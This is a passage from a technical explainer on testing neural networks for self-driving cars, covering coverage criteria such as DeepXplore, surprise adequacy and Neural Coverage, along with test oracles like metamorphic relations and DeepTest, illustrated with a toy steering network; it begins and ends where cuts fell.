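3. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Calculate how the objective below changes with each pixel, keeping the weights fixed.
5. Adjust the image a little in the direction that increases the objective, within limits that keep it realistic.
6. Repeat until the networks disagree, save the image, and start again from another one until coverage is high enough.

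```
objective = (sum over the other networks k of F_k(x)[c])
            - λ1 × F_j(x)[c]
            + λ2 × f_n(x)
```

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. A larger λ1 gives more weight to changing network j's answer, and a larger λ2 gives more weight to activating the neuron. The image is changed by *gradient ascent* to increase the value of the formula. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's weights. The formula applies to classifiers. For steering, the paper's example of a disagreement is one car turning left while others turn right.

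An example of the search uses the toy network and a second network that is identical except for a weight of 0 on h3. On image A (0.2 and 0.6, the overcast right bend), both steer 8 degrees to the right and h3 is inactive. Because a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 also has a slope of 0, the search has to use the value before the activation function, x1 + x2 − 1, which rises with brightness. If each step brightens both halves by 0.1, h3 outputs 0.2 after two steps, and the toy network steers 4 degrees to the right while the other still steers 8. After four steps the image is C, the sunny right bend, and the toy network steers 4 degrees to the left while the other still steers 8 degrees to the right.

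DeepXplore keeps images realistic by limiting how they can be changed. One limit allows only brightening every pixel equally. Another allows changes only inside one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens, and a third allows only small dark patches that imitate dirt.

Pei and colleagues ran the program on the 15 networks from their code coverage comparison, three for each of five tasks (classifying digits, classifying photographs, steering, detecting malware in PDF files, and detecting malware in Android apps). The networks had 132,057 neurons in total. From 2,000 starting images per run, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks. Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. The higher coverage mainly shows that the search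 works, since the program searches for inactive neurons and random selection does not.

Its tests may also be useful for training. The team added 100 of the generated images to the 60,000 training images of three digit-recognition networks and retrained them. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The networks labeled the generated images by majority vote, which saves human work but can produce wrong labels. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of disagreement, and the team did not repeat it on the steering networks.

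Another experiment does, by running the search on digits with λ2 = 0 and with λ2 = 1:

| Run | Coverage without / with the neuron term | Disagreements without / with | Average pixel distance without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 871 / 776 | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 789 / 680 | 194.6 / 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 734 / 658 | 170.8 / 182.7 |

Adding the neuron term raised coverage by just over one percentage point, but the search found about a tenth fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argue that the lower number matters less because the images were more diverse. However, they measure diversity by the distance between each new image and the one it started from. A large distance shows that the search changed the image a lot, not that it found more faults.

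### Pairs of neurons

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC, with its pairs of tests that isolate one condition, to neurons in neighbouring layers. A neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition, and a neuron in the next layer plays the decision. Each neuron has a sign, which is positive if ReLU leaves its value unchanged and negative if ReLU replaces it with zero. The tester also sets a rule for what counts as a significant change of value, such as a doubling. Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria:

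| Criterion | Condition neuron | Rest of its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | keeps its signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes value only | keeps its signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keeps its signs | changes value only |
| Value-value | changes value only | keeps its signs | changes value only |

The score is the share of neuron pairs for which the test set contains two suitable inputs. The paper also allows groups of neurons in place of single neurons.

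The paper illustrates sign-sign coverage with three neurons that feed a decision neuron through weights of 2, −7 and 1:

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −7 × 2 = −14 |

These are the values before ReLU. Neuron 1 and the decision neuron change sign, while neurons 2 and 3 do not (0 counts as positive), so the tests cover the pair of neuron 1 and the decision neuron. Sun and colleagues describe this as evidence that neuron 1 independently affects the decision, but in their own example the decision neuron turned negative because neuron 2 rose from 0 to 2. If only neuron 1 had switched off, the decision neuron would have been at 0, which still counts as positive. MC/DC can attribute a change in the decision to one condition because the other conditions stay the same. Here only the signs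 of the other neurons stay the same, and their values can change by any amount.

The criteria are more demanding than neuron coverage. One of the digit networks in the study has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 152 goals for neuron coverage but 2,860 pairs of neurons between adjacent hidden layers alone. Sun and colleagues prove that a test set with complete sign-sign coverage also has complete neuron coverage, since a neuron that changes sign must be active on one of the two tests. A criterion that is stronger in this sense is harder to satisfy, but it doesn't necessarily expose more failures.

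To generate tests, the method fixes which neurons are on and off for a given input, which turns the network into a set of linear equations. A solver can then find the nearest second input that makes the required change. On ten small digit-recognition networks, the method reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples. For networks with millions of neurons, a gradient search replaces the solver, but it may miss pairs that exist.

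### Important neurons and paths

Neuron coverage gives every neuron equal weight, although some hardly affect the output. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, concentrate on those that affect it most. They find them with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the network's output among the neurons that produced it, one layer at a time from the back. If a_j is the output of neuron j, w_jk its weight to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k the share that neuron k has already received, then:

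```
R_j = sum over k of [ a_j × w_jk / (sum over i of a_i × w_ik) ] × R_k
```

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. On image C, h2 receives 20 × 0.4 = 8 and h3 receives −20 × 0.6 = −12. These values add up to the steering angle of −4.

The method adds up these shares over the training data and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals in one layer. It then groups each of these neurons' training outputs into clusters, choosing the number of clusters automatically. *Importance-driven coverage* is the proportion of all combinations of clusters that the tests reach, where each test counts towards the combination nearest to it.

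Frame C finally increases coverage under this criterion. Suppose that neurons 2 and 3 are the important ones and that each has a low cluster centred on 0.2 and a high one centred on 0.7. Frames A (low-high) and B (high-low) cover two of the four combinations. Frame C (high-high) covers a third, which raises coverage from 50% to 75%. This increase gives the tester a reason to keep the frame, which matters if the network fails when both features appear together.

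The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations in the experiments. On one digit-recognition network, the same kind of test set covered 65.8% of combinations with six neurons but 18.1% with ten. Using all 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give 1.9 × 10^25 combinations.

Gerasimou and colleagues also tested a DAVE-2 steering network by adding noise either to the 200 pixels most relevant to the steering or to 200 random pixels. Coverage was higher with noise in the relevant pixels, but only by about 1.5% on average. This suggests that coverage responds somewhat more to changes in the pixels that most influence the network's steering, though a driver may not consider those pixels important.

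A more serious problem is that the ranking comes from the training data. In the toy network, h3 contributed nothing on any overcast image, so a ranking by size of contribution would put it last. A tester who followed that ranking would skip the one neuron with an untrained weight.

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relevance scores to select the most relevant neurons in every layer for a given input. These neurons form a *critical decision path* through the network. *NPC* merges similar paths from the training data into a graph of the network's typical decisions. *Structure-based path coverage* rises when a test takes a path with different neurons, and *activation-based path coverage* rises when the path is similar but its neurons have different output values.

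These paths seem to matter to the networks' predictions, which changed in 98.9% of cases on average when Xie and colleagues blanked out the neurons along them. A path also corresponds more closely to a route through a program than a single neuron does. But the method is mainly for classifiers, so it would need some adaptation to networks that predict a steering angle. Like the importance ranking, it is also based on the network's behavior on its training data.

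### Is a neuron like a branch?

Pei and colleagues justify neuron coverage by comparing neurons with the parts of a program. A neuron that outputs 0 does not affect later layers, just as a line of code that never runs does not affect the result. The comparison is almost literal for a ReLU neuron with a threshold of 0, since max(0, z) is the same as "if z > 0, return z, otherwise return 0".

The comparison does not hold for any other threshold, because nothing in the computation changes when a neuron's output passes 0.5 or 0.75. Pei and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments.

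The score can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an engineer doubles h2 in the toy network and halves its output weight from 20 to 10. The steering is identical on every image, but on image A h2 now outputs 0.8 instead of 0.4 and passes a threshold of 0.5. Multisection and boundary coverage avoid this problem because h2's range doubles too. In some experiments, Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs within each layer, but this always gives the most active neuron in the layer a value of 1, so every image activates at least one neuron per layer.

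Neurons also tend to be less specialized than program branches. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images on LeNet-5, where an image activated about 84 of 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. They concluded that neuron coverage reflects how many of the network's rules the tests exercise. The difference is real, but more than half of the neurons active for one digit were also active for a different one. Activating such a neuron on one digit therefore gives little evidence of how the network uses it on another.

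A useful criterion must also be hard enough to satisfy that it separates good test sets from poor ones, but not impossible. Neuron coverage is often too easy. Starting from 12 images, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage on each steering network in about 10 to 12 seconds. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. In PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues intended these layers to serve as the steering controller.

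Finer criteria can fail in the opposite way. With k = 10,000, each neuron has 10,000 sections and each test reaches at most one of them, so full coverage requires at least 10,000 tests, and more if any two fall in the same section. Counting top-k patterns is hardly more informative. On one of the photograph networks that Ma and colleagues tested, 5,000 images produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, so the score was little more than a count of the images. Xie and colleagues note more generally that coarse criteria miss some of the network's logic, while very fine ones require huge numbers of tests that trigger nearly the same logic.

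Testing every possible pattern of active and inactive neurons is the closest equivalent to testing every path through a program. Sun and colleagues call this *safety coverage* and consider it intractable. Two of the steering networks in the DeepXplore study have 1,560 neurons each, so each could have up to 2^1560 patterns, or about 10^470.

Tests can cover the toy network completely and still miss a failure. Apart from ties, the network has four patterns, because either h1 or h2 is active and h3 is on or off. Images A and B cover the two patterns with h3 off. An image with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.6 covers the pattern with h2 and h3 active, and its mirror image covers the one with h1 and h3 active. On both of these images, the network steers 2 degrees too far left. If the oracle allows an error of 3 degrees, the network passes all four tests with 100% safety coverage. Image C has the same pattern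 as the third test, but the network's error on it is 12 degrees.

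## Coverage relative to training data and driving conditions

The four tests covered every activation pattern of the toy network but missed the failure on image C. Image C's neuron outputs are further from those of the training data than the outputs of any of the four tests are. Some criteria are designed to measure this kind of distance. Others count which combinations of weather, road and traffic the tests contain, without using the neurons.

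### Surprise

An *activation trace* is the list of neuron outputs that one input produces in one or more layers. For example, the hidden-layer trace of image C is (0, 0.4, 0.6). In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) use *surprise adequacy* to measure how far a test's activation trace lies from those of the training data. In their view, a good test set ranges from familiar images to very unusual ones.

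The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one:

```
density(x) = average over training inputs x_i of K(trace(x) - trace(x_i))
LSA(x)     = -log(density(x))
```

K is a bell-shaped function that is highest when the two traces coincide. A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. For a classifier, the density calculation includes only training inputs with the same predicted class as the test input.

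Using every neuron takes too much computation, so Kim and colleagues use one layer and drop neurons whose outputs hardly vary on the training data. Dropping neurons can be dangerous. In the toy network, h3 never varies on the overcast training images, so the method drops it. The traces of images A and C then both shrink to (0, 0.4), so the sunny image on which the network steers the wrong way gets the same surprise as the overcast one.

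The distance-based version is for classifiers. It finds the nearest training trace of the predicted class, then finds the trace of another class nearest to that training trace, and divides the first distance by the second:

```
DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b
dist_a = distance from trace(x) to the nearest training trace of the same class
dist_b = distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class
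```

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the training data contain two pedestrians, with traces (1, 0) and (2, 0), and two cyclists, with traces (6, 0) and (7, 3). The network classifies three new images as pedestrians. For all three, the nearest pedestrian trace is (2, 0). The cyclist trace nearest to (2, 0) is (6, 0), at a distance of 4.

| Image | Trace | dist_a | dist_b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
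| P | (2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Q | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| R | (4, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The ratio should indicate how close an image is to the boundary between classes, but only roughly. R lies halfway to a cyclist and Q does not, yet they get the same score because dist_b is measured from the training trace, not from the new image. Steering networks have no classes, so Kim and colleagues use only the likelihood version for them.

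*Surprise coverage* turns these values into a percentage. The tester sets an upper bound U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With U = 1 and four buckets, P falls in the first bucket and Q and R in the second, so coverage is 50%. With U = 2, all three fall in the first bucket and coverage is 25%. Some bound is necessary because an image can be arbitrarily surprising and still irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. But there is no obvious value for the bound. Kim and colleagues chose bounds by hand, from 5 to 2,000 for the likelihood version. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses the lowest and highest surprise among all the test inputs, as Kim and colleagues suggested when asked for advice.

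On a DAVE-2 steering network, surprise coverage rose much more than neuron coverage when Kim and colleagues added new kinds of image to the test set. The 5,614 ordinary test images covered 30% of the surprise coverage buckets. Kim and colleagues then added three sets of 700 images in turn. Images with a black rectangle raised coverage to 42%, images with several rectangles left it unchanged, and images with altered lighting raised it to 76%. Neuron coverage rose from 79.6% to 83.1% over the same steps. They did not add ordinary images for comparison. Chen and colleagues, who kept test sets the same size, found at least a moderate correlation between the likelihood version of surprise coverage and test effectiveness on more than half of their datasets and networks.

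The 2018 paper's best-known figure is a 77.5% improvement in accuracy from retraining on a wider range of surprise. This is a relative improvement, measured on handwritten digits altered by one attack. Accuracy was 15.6% after retraining with 100 images from the lowest quarter of the range and 27.7% with 100 images from the whole range. Retraining greatly reduced the steering network's error, but using the whole range was not the best choice for any of the three kinds of altered image, and it was the worst for altered lighting.

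The choice of layer also matters. On most layers of the digit network, surprise separated adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack from ordinary digits almost perfectly. But on the last hidden layer, the likelihood version of surprise was lower for the adversarial examples than for the ordinary digits. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer throughout because earlier work had found that deeper layers tend to do better.

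### Saving on labels at Hyundai

Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, tried surprise on an industrial problem. Hyundai was developing a network for *semantic segmentation*, which assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, lane marking or vehicle. People have to label the training and test images by colouring in each region by hand. Hyundai's own costs are confidential, so the team used Google's public prices at the time and estimated that labelling one second of video, with three workers per image, would cost 300 to 600 dollars.

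If the network does well on unsurprising images, engineers could skip labelling them. The likelihood version was too slow for this because it compares each new trace with every stored training trace. The team replaced it with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which needs only the mean of the training traces and their covariance matrix (a table of how much the neurons' outputs vary and how far they rise and fall together):

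```
MDSA(x) = sqrt( (a - μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a - μ) )
```

Here a is the new trace, μ is the mean and S is the covariance matrix. For a single neuron, surprise is the number of standard deviations between its output and the mean. If a neuron averaged 0.5 in training with a standard deviation of 0.1, an output of 0.8 has a surprise of 3. This method processed about 55,000 pixels per second instead of 249.

The shortcut can fail when training traces form separate clusters. If half of a neuron's training outputs were 0 and half were 1, an output of 0.5 would have a surprise of zero, even though it never occurred in training. This seems not to have mattered on Hyundai's data, since the two versions ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.98.

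The team measured performance by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where the network's and the human's regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. Across 2,186 test images, those with higher surprise tended to have lower IoU. The rank correlation was −0.72 for road, −0.61 for road markers such as arrows, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes. Complex shadows, groups of vehicles and strong headlights at night produced high surprise, and empty road produced low surprise.

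These correlations are strong enough to save money. When the team skipped the least surprising half of the images and accepted the network's output on them as correct, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. But the saving depends on how much error the engineers will accept. Skipping 40% meant accepting vehicle regions with an average IoU of about 0.9 as perfect.

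An IoU threshold of 0.5 is also lenient for safety purposes. The team computed one IoU for all vehicles in an image together, so a network that found a nearby car of 10,000 pixels but completely missed a distant one of 200 would still score 0.98. None of the 14 classes was for pedestrians. The failures that remain among the skipped images are those where the network's internal behaviour looked normal, so without labels the engineers have no reason to check them.

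Surprise was less useful for choosing training data. The team started with 16,750 images from a later recording campaign, added images that contained vehicles, retrained the network and measured its IoU on vehicle bodies, which had been 0.383 before the additions:

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
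| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Every addition helped, but the choice of images made little difference. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that high surprise helps most when engineers can add only a few images. The evidence for even this is weak, because each cell comes from one training run and high surprise leads low surprise by only 0.002 in the top row.

### Combinations of driving conditions

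Surprise is a single number, so an empty bucket gives the tester little idea of which images to collect. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) instead count coverage goals that people can describe. Experts list the operating conditions, such as weather and landscape, and the possible values of each. ISO 26262 already highly recommends dividing a program's inputs into classes in this way when deriving tests.

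Covering every combination quickly becomes impossible. Three conditions with three values each have 3³ = 27 combinations, but 20 such conditions have 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401. *Projection coverage* therefore looks at only k conditions at a time:

```
k-projection coverage =
    combinations of values, over every group of k conditions, that some test contains
    / all such combinations that can occur
```

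For k = 2 and 20 conditions, there are 190 pairs of conditions with 9 combinations each, or 1,710 goals. For k = 3, there are 1,140 groups with 27 combinations each, or 30,780 goals. The paper gives 10,260, apparently from multiplying by 9 instead of 27. Covering the goals can take far fewer tests than there are goals, since each test with 20 conditions covers 190 pairs at once.

With three conditions, nine scenes are enough to cover every pair. The cells of this table give the traffic for each scene:

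| | Motorway | City | Country road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | none | light | heavy |
| **Rain** | light | heavy | none |
| **Fog** | heavy | none | light |

There are 3 × 9 = 27 pairs, and the nine scenes cover three each with no repeats, so coverage for k = 2 is 100%. However, the scenes include only a third of the full combinations. They contain fog in the city, heavy traffic in fog and heavy traffic in the city, but never all three together, so a network that fails only when all three occur would still pass.

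Experts can also give important values a weight, which sets how many images each combination needs. The weights multiply, so if fog and city each have a weight of 3, the pair needs 9 images. Rules can exclude combinations that can't occur. These additions make it hard to find the smallest sufficient test set, so Cheng and colleagues use an integer programming solver. Their prototype, built for a network that detects the car ahead, proposes missing scenes and then generates the images with a traffic simulator and image synthesis software.

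On the toy network, this approach finds the fault that likelihood-based surprise missed. With two conditions, the direction of the bend and the light, images A and B cover two of the four combinations, and the list shows that both missing combinations involve sunshine. But this works only because someone thought to list light as a condition. The criterion also requires someone to record the conditions for every image, and it treats all images of fog in the city as interchangeable.

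*Input distribution coverage*, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published in 2023, gets the list of conditions from the data instead. It trains a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and one that rebuilds the image from them. *TEASMA* (2023) explains that the training aims to make each number correspond to one feature of the images. The method then divides each number's range into sections and counts the combinations of sections that the tests reach, again for small groups of numbers. With ten numbers and five sections each, there would be 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations for pairs of numbers.

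Nobody has to list the conditions or annotate the images, but the features may not match conditions that people can name. One number might track brightness while another mixes road width with the colour of the verge. It would then be hard to plan recordings that cover a missing combination.

The method also counts only images that resemble the autoencoder's training data. With neuron criteria, by contrast, images that no camera would record can raise coverage. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) points out that none of the test generators it reviews, including DeepXplore's successors, checks for such images. However, restricting the count this way relies on the training data to represent the car's operating conditions. If the data contain only overcast days, sunny images may not be counted, even if the car will encounter many of them.

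### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, return to the inside of the network but treat a whole layer as the basic unit. Their criterion, *Neural Coverage* or NLC, reached its conference version in 2023. They first set out eight requirements for any coverage criterion for neural networks:

1. It describes the continuous output of a neuron precisely, without cutting it into on and off.
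2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to how densely the outputs cluster.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. It uses matrix calculations, which graphics processors do quickly.
7. It is cheap to update when new tests arrive.
8. It has no settings to tune.

By their assessment, only NLC meets all eight requirements, but this is weaker evidence for NLC because they wrote both the requirements and the criterion. The last requirement does address a real nuisance, as the upper bound's effect on surprise coverage shows.

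NLC adds up the absolute values in each layer's covariance matrix:

```
cov(i, j) = average over tests of (output_i - mean_i) × (output_j - mean_j)
NLC       = sum over layers of [ sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)| / m² ]
```

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. In the toy network's hidden layer, images A and B give h1 and h2 a variance of 0.04 each and a covariance of −0.04, which counts twice. The total is 0.16, and dividing by 3² gives a score of 0.018. Adding image C raises the score to 0.037, about double, so a tester using NLC would keep this sunny image. Adding a second copy of image A instead of image C lowers the score to 0.016, because the outputs are less spread out on average.

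Yuan and colleagues knew that the variance can fall when tests are added, so they update the score only when it increases. They also suggest that a score that has stopped rising indicates that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. However, the score would also stop rising if a tester kept adding copies of image A.

### What a coverage criterion must do

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also proposed surprise adequacy, which Yuan and colleagues had rated below NLC, so they have a stake in the matter. Their main argument is mathematical, though, and easy to check. They require three properties:

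- *Monotonicity*: adding tests never lowers the score. If every test in X is also in Y, then score(X) ≤ score(Y).
- *Order independence*: the same tests get the same score in any order.
- *A known maximum*: testers can express the score as a share of goals met and decide when to stop.

If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original two tests. Counting only increases in variance prevents the score from falling as tests are added, but makes it depend on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25 and then rises to 62.5.

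To measure how much the order of the tests matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard sets of test photographs 20 times and computed NLC on three networks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These gaps are much smaller than in the four-test example. They would matter to a team comparing test sets with similar scores, but not if the scores differed by a factor of two. Fixing the order would make the score repeatable, but it would still depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

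Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave NLC no maximum, arguing that full coverage misleads testers. On one network, CIFAR-10's training images alone raised neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.2 to 100%, so the score could not guide further testing. They advise developers to raise NLC as high as they can. Kim and colleagues object that this gives developers no rule for when to stop, though they acknowledge that 100% coverage is rarely practical in ordinary software either.

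Applied to the measures in this section, the three properties give the following picture:

| Measure | Monotonic | Order-independent | Known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage, fixed bounds | yes | yes | yes |
| Surprise coverage, bounds recalculated from the tests | no | yes | yes |
| Projection coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| Input distribution coverage, fixed autoencoder | yes | yes | yes |
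| NLC as a plain formula | no | yes | no |
| NLC counting only increases | yes | no | no |

The second row describes a weakness in the critics' own measure. Four tests with surprise values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 fill all four buckets when the upper bound U is 1. If a fifth test has a surprise of 4 and the tester raises U to match, the first four tests all fall into one bucket and coverage drops from 100% to 50%. Chen and colleagues avoided this by setting the bounds once for all their test sets, but a development team that keeps collecting images would have to either keep changing the bounds or use outdated ones.

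Kim and colleagues also object to how NLC combines numbers. Adding up absolute values loses the structure of the matrix, because very different correlation patterns can have the same sum. Adding up the layers lets one of them dominate, and the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network they examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately. They also suggest replacing the sum of absolute values with the determinant, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over, but acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and would not fix the basic problems. The determinant also equals zero whenever a test set has no more tests than the layer has neurons.

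They also agree with two arguments for NLC, that thresholds distort continuous outputs and that having nothing to tune is an advantage. They think NLC can still help guide programs that generate tests, and they call the experiment on this properly designed. In that experiment, a program guided by NLC produced 8,716 misclassified images out of 10,000 generated from CIFAR-10, compared with 4,730 for random changes. They leave open whether someone could devise a continuous measure with the properties they want.

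### Should diverse or failing tests score higher?

The two teams disagree just as much about how to judge a criterion. Nobody knows the true coverage of a test set, so Yuan and colleagues built sets whose ranking they considered obvious. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs with two sets of noisy copies of 100 of those photographs, one containing 10,000 copies and the other 100,000. They reasoned that the real photographs should score highest because they are the most diverse. On one network, NLC gave the real photographs 1.03, the larger noisy set 0.47 and the smaller one 0.05. Multisection coverage with 100 sections gave 8.5%, 28.4% and 27.0% in the same order, which ranks the real photographs last.

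Kim and colleagues answer that diversity depends on whether it is judged by eye or by neuron outputs, since noisy copies that look alike to a person may produce quite different outputs. They found that neurons took each value about as often on noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs as on the full test set. This shows that the ranking is an assumption, but it is an odd defence of the noisy set. Someone testing a driving network for sensor noise might want thousands of noisy copies of one street, but would learn very little from them about unfamiliar streets.

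Yuan and colleagues also assumed that adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary test images because they reveal more failures. Kim and colleagues reject this assumption more convincingly. In ordinary software, a test can expose a bug while running only a small part of the code, and a large suite can run nearly all of the code without finding any bugs. Likewise, a test set of only extreme cases can find many failures but leave normal driving untested.

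The most specific disagreement is about images that an attack has altered without changing the network's answer. Yuan and colleagues ranked 1,000 of these below the full test set because they cause no new errors. Kim and colleagues think such images can be valuable because they lie closer to the point where the answer would change. Of the 101 mutants they made of a CIFAR-10 network, the ordinary test images killed 44 and altered versions of those images killed 46. A difference of two mutants on one dataset is weak evidence that altered images are better, but it shows that the opposite ranking can't be assumed.

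Kim and colleagues propose starting with a small test set, adding tests step by step, and measuring how much a criterion responds at each step, instead of relying on assumed rankings. They also want criteria judged on real faults, or on artificial ones until a good collection of real faults exists. This second check matters more because the three formal properties are easy to satisfy. For example, a criterion that only counted images, up to a limit of 10,000, would have all three.

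## Deciding when an output is wrong

Coverage scores don't measure whether the network's outputs are right. A tester needs an oracle for that, but the images that raise coverage are often new and unlabelled. Testers call this the oracle problem, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes it as a major bottleneck.

### Labels, disagreement and known changes

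The most direct oracle is a human label. For a recorded frame, the driver's steering angle can serve as the label, but it is only one of several safe angles, and the driver may have steered badly. The angle also applies only to the original frame, so once a program has altered the image, someone has to decide whether the angle is still right.

DeepXplore avoids the need for labels by comparing the outputs of different networks, a method called *differential testing* that engineers also use on compilers. If two compilers turn the same program into code that gives different results, at least one has a bug. When two networks disagree, the method doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether both are. Steering angles rarely match exactly, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

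Disagreement between networks cannot reveal an error that they all share. Pei and colleagues consider such errors unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently, but their own three steering networks all followed the DAVE-2 design and were trained on the same driving data. If the recording car had stored every steering angle half a second late, all three networks would learn to turn late, and their outputs would match. The outputs would also match the human labels if the test frames came from the same car.

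Very similar networks are hard to test against each other for the same reason. Pei and colleagues compared a digit-recognition network with variants of itself. When the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, a search of 1,000 steps found no input that the two networks classified differently. When they differed by 10,000 images, the search found one after about 257 steps on average.

However, networks trained on different labels can expose labelling errors. Pei and colleagues trained one digit-recognition network on correct labels and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. But the experiment needed a network trained on correct labels, which a team with bad data may not have.

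A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the output should respond to a known change in the input. *DeepRoad* (2018) applies the idea to steering networks and illustrates it with the sine function. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x), a tester can run a sine program on x and −x and check that one result is the negative of the other, without knowing either correct value.

Two such relations expose the fault in the toy steering network:

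| Relation | First image | Second image | Expected | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More light leaves the steering unchanged | A: (0.2, 0.6), +8° | C: (0.6, 1.0) | +8° | −4° |
| A mirror image reverses the steering | C: (0.6, 1.0), −4° | C mirrored: (1.0, 0.6) | +4° | −20° |

Neither relation needs a human label. But like local robustness, both test only consistency, so a network that always steers straight ahead satisfies them.

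The relation can also be wrong. Mirroring a real road scene puts the traffic on the wrong side. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists a relation under which the density and direction of fog should not affect the steering angle. This is reasonable as long as the lane remains visible, but the same relation for speed would be dangerous because a car should slow down in dense fog.

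### DeepTest

*DeepTest* combines a metamorphic relation with neuron coverage. Tian and colleagues tested three networks from a public steering competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Rambo, which came second, merges three convolutional networks and takes the differences between consecutive frames as input. Chauffeur came third and steers using features from the previous 100 frames. Epoch, a single convolutional network, came sixth. The team trained Epoch themselves because no trained version was public.

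The program alters recorded frames in nine ways. It can change the brightness or contrast, shift, enlarge, shear or rotate the image, blur it, or add artificial fog or rain. A search then combines these alterations:

1. Take a recorded frame.
2. Choose two alterations and random settings for them, preferring alterations that have already raised coverage on this frame.
3. Apply both to the frame.
4. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier test activated, keep it as a test and as a new starting point.
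5. After a set number of failed attempts, move on to another image.

The 100 recorded frames activated 25% of Epoch's neurons. Applying seven of the alterations one at a time, each at ten settings, produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 41%. The guided search reached 51% with 221 images, but it could apply several alterations to the same frame, so the higher coverage may not be due to the guidance alone.

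To decide whether an output is wrong, Tian and colleagues could have required the same angle before and after an alteration. That would have flagged many harmless differences, so they used a looser rule:

```
(human angle on the original frame - network's angle on the altered copy)²
    <= λ × MSE
```

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered frames, and λ sets the tolerance. The rule assumes that the original human label still applies to the altered copy. Because it uses that label, it can catch a network that always steers straight ahead, which a comparison of the network's two outputs would miss.

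The team divided angles by 25 degrees, the car's maximum, so that they run from −1 to 1. Suppose that the driver steered 5 degrees to the right (0.2), but with added rain the network steers 7.5 degrees to the left (−0.3). The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. With Chauffeur's reported MSE of 0.06, the verdict depends on λ:

| λ | λ × MSE | Largest error allowed | Counted as an error? |
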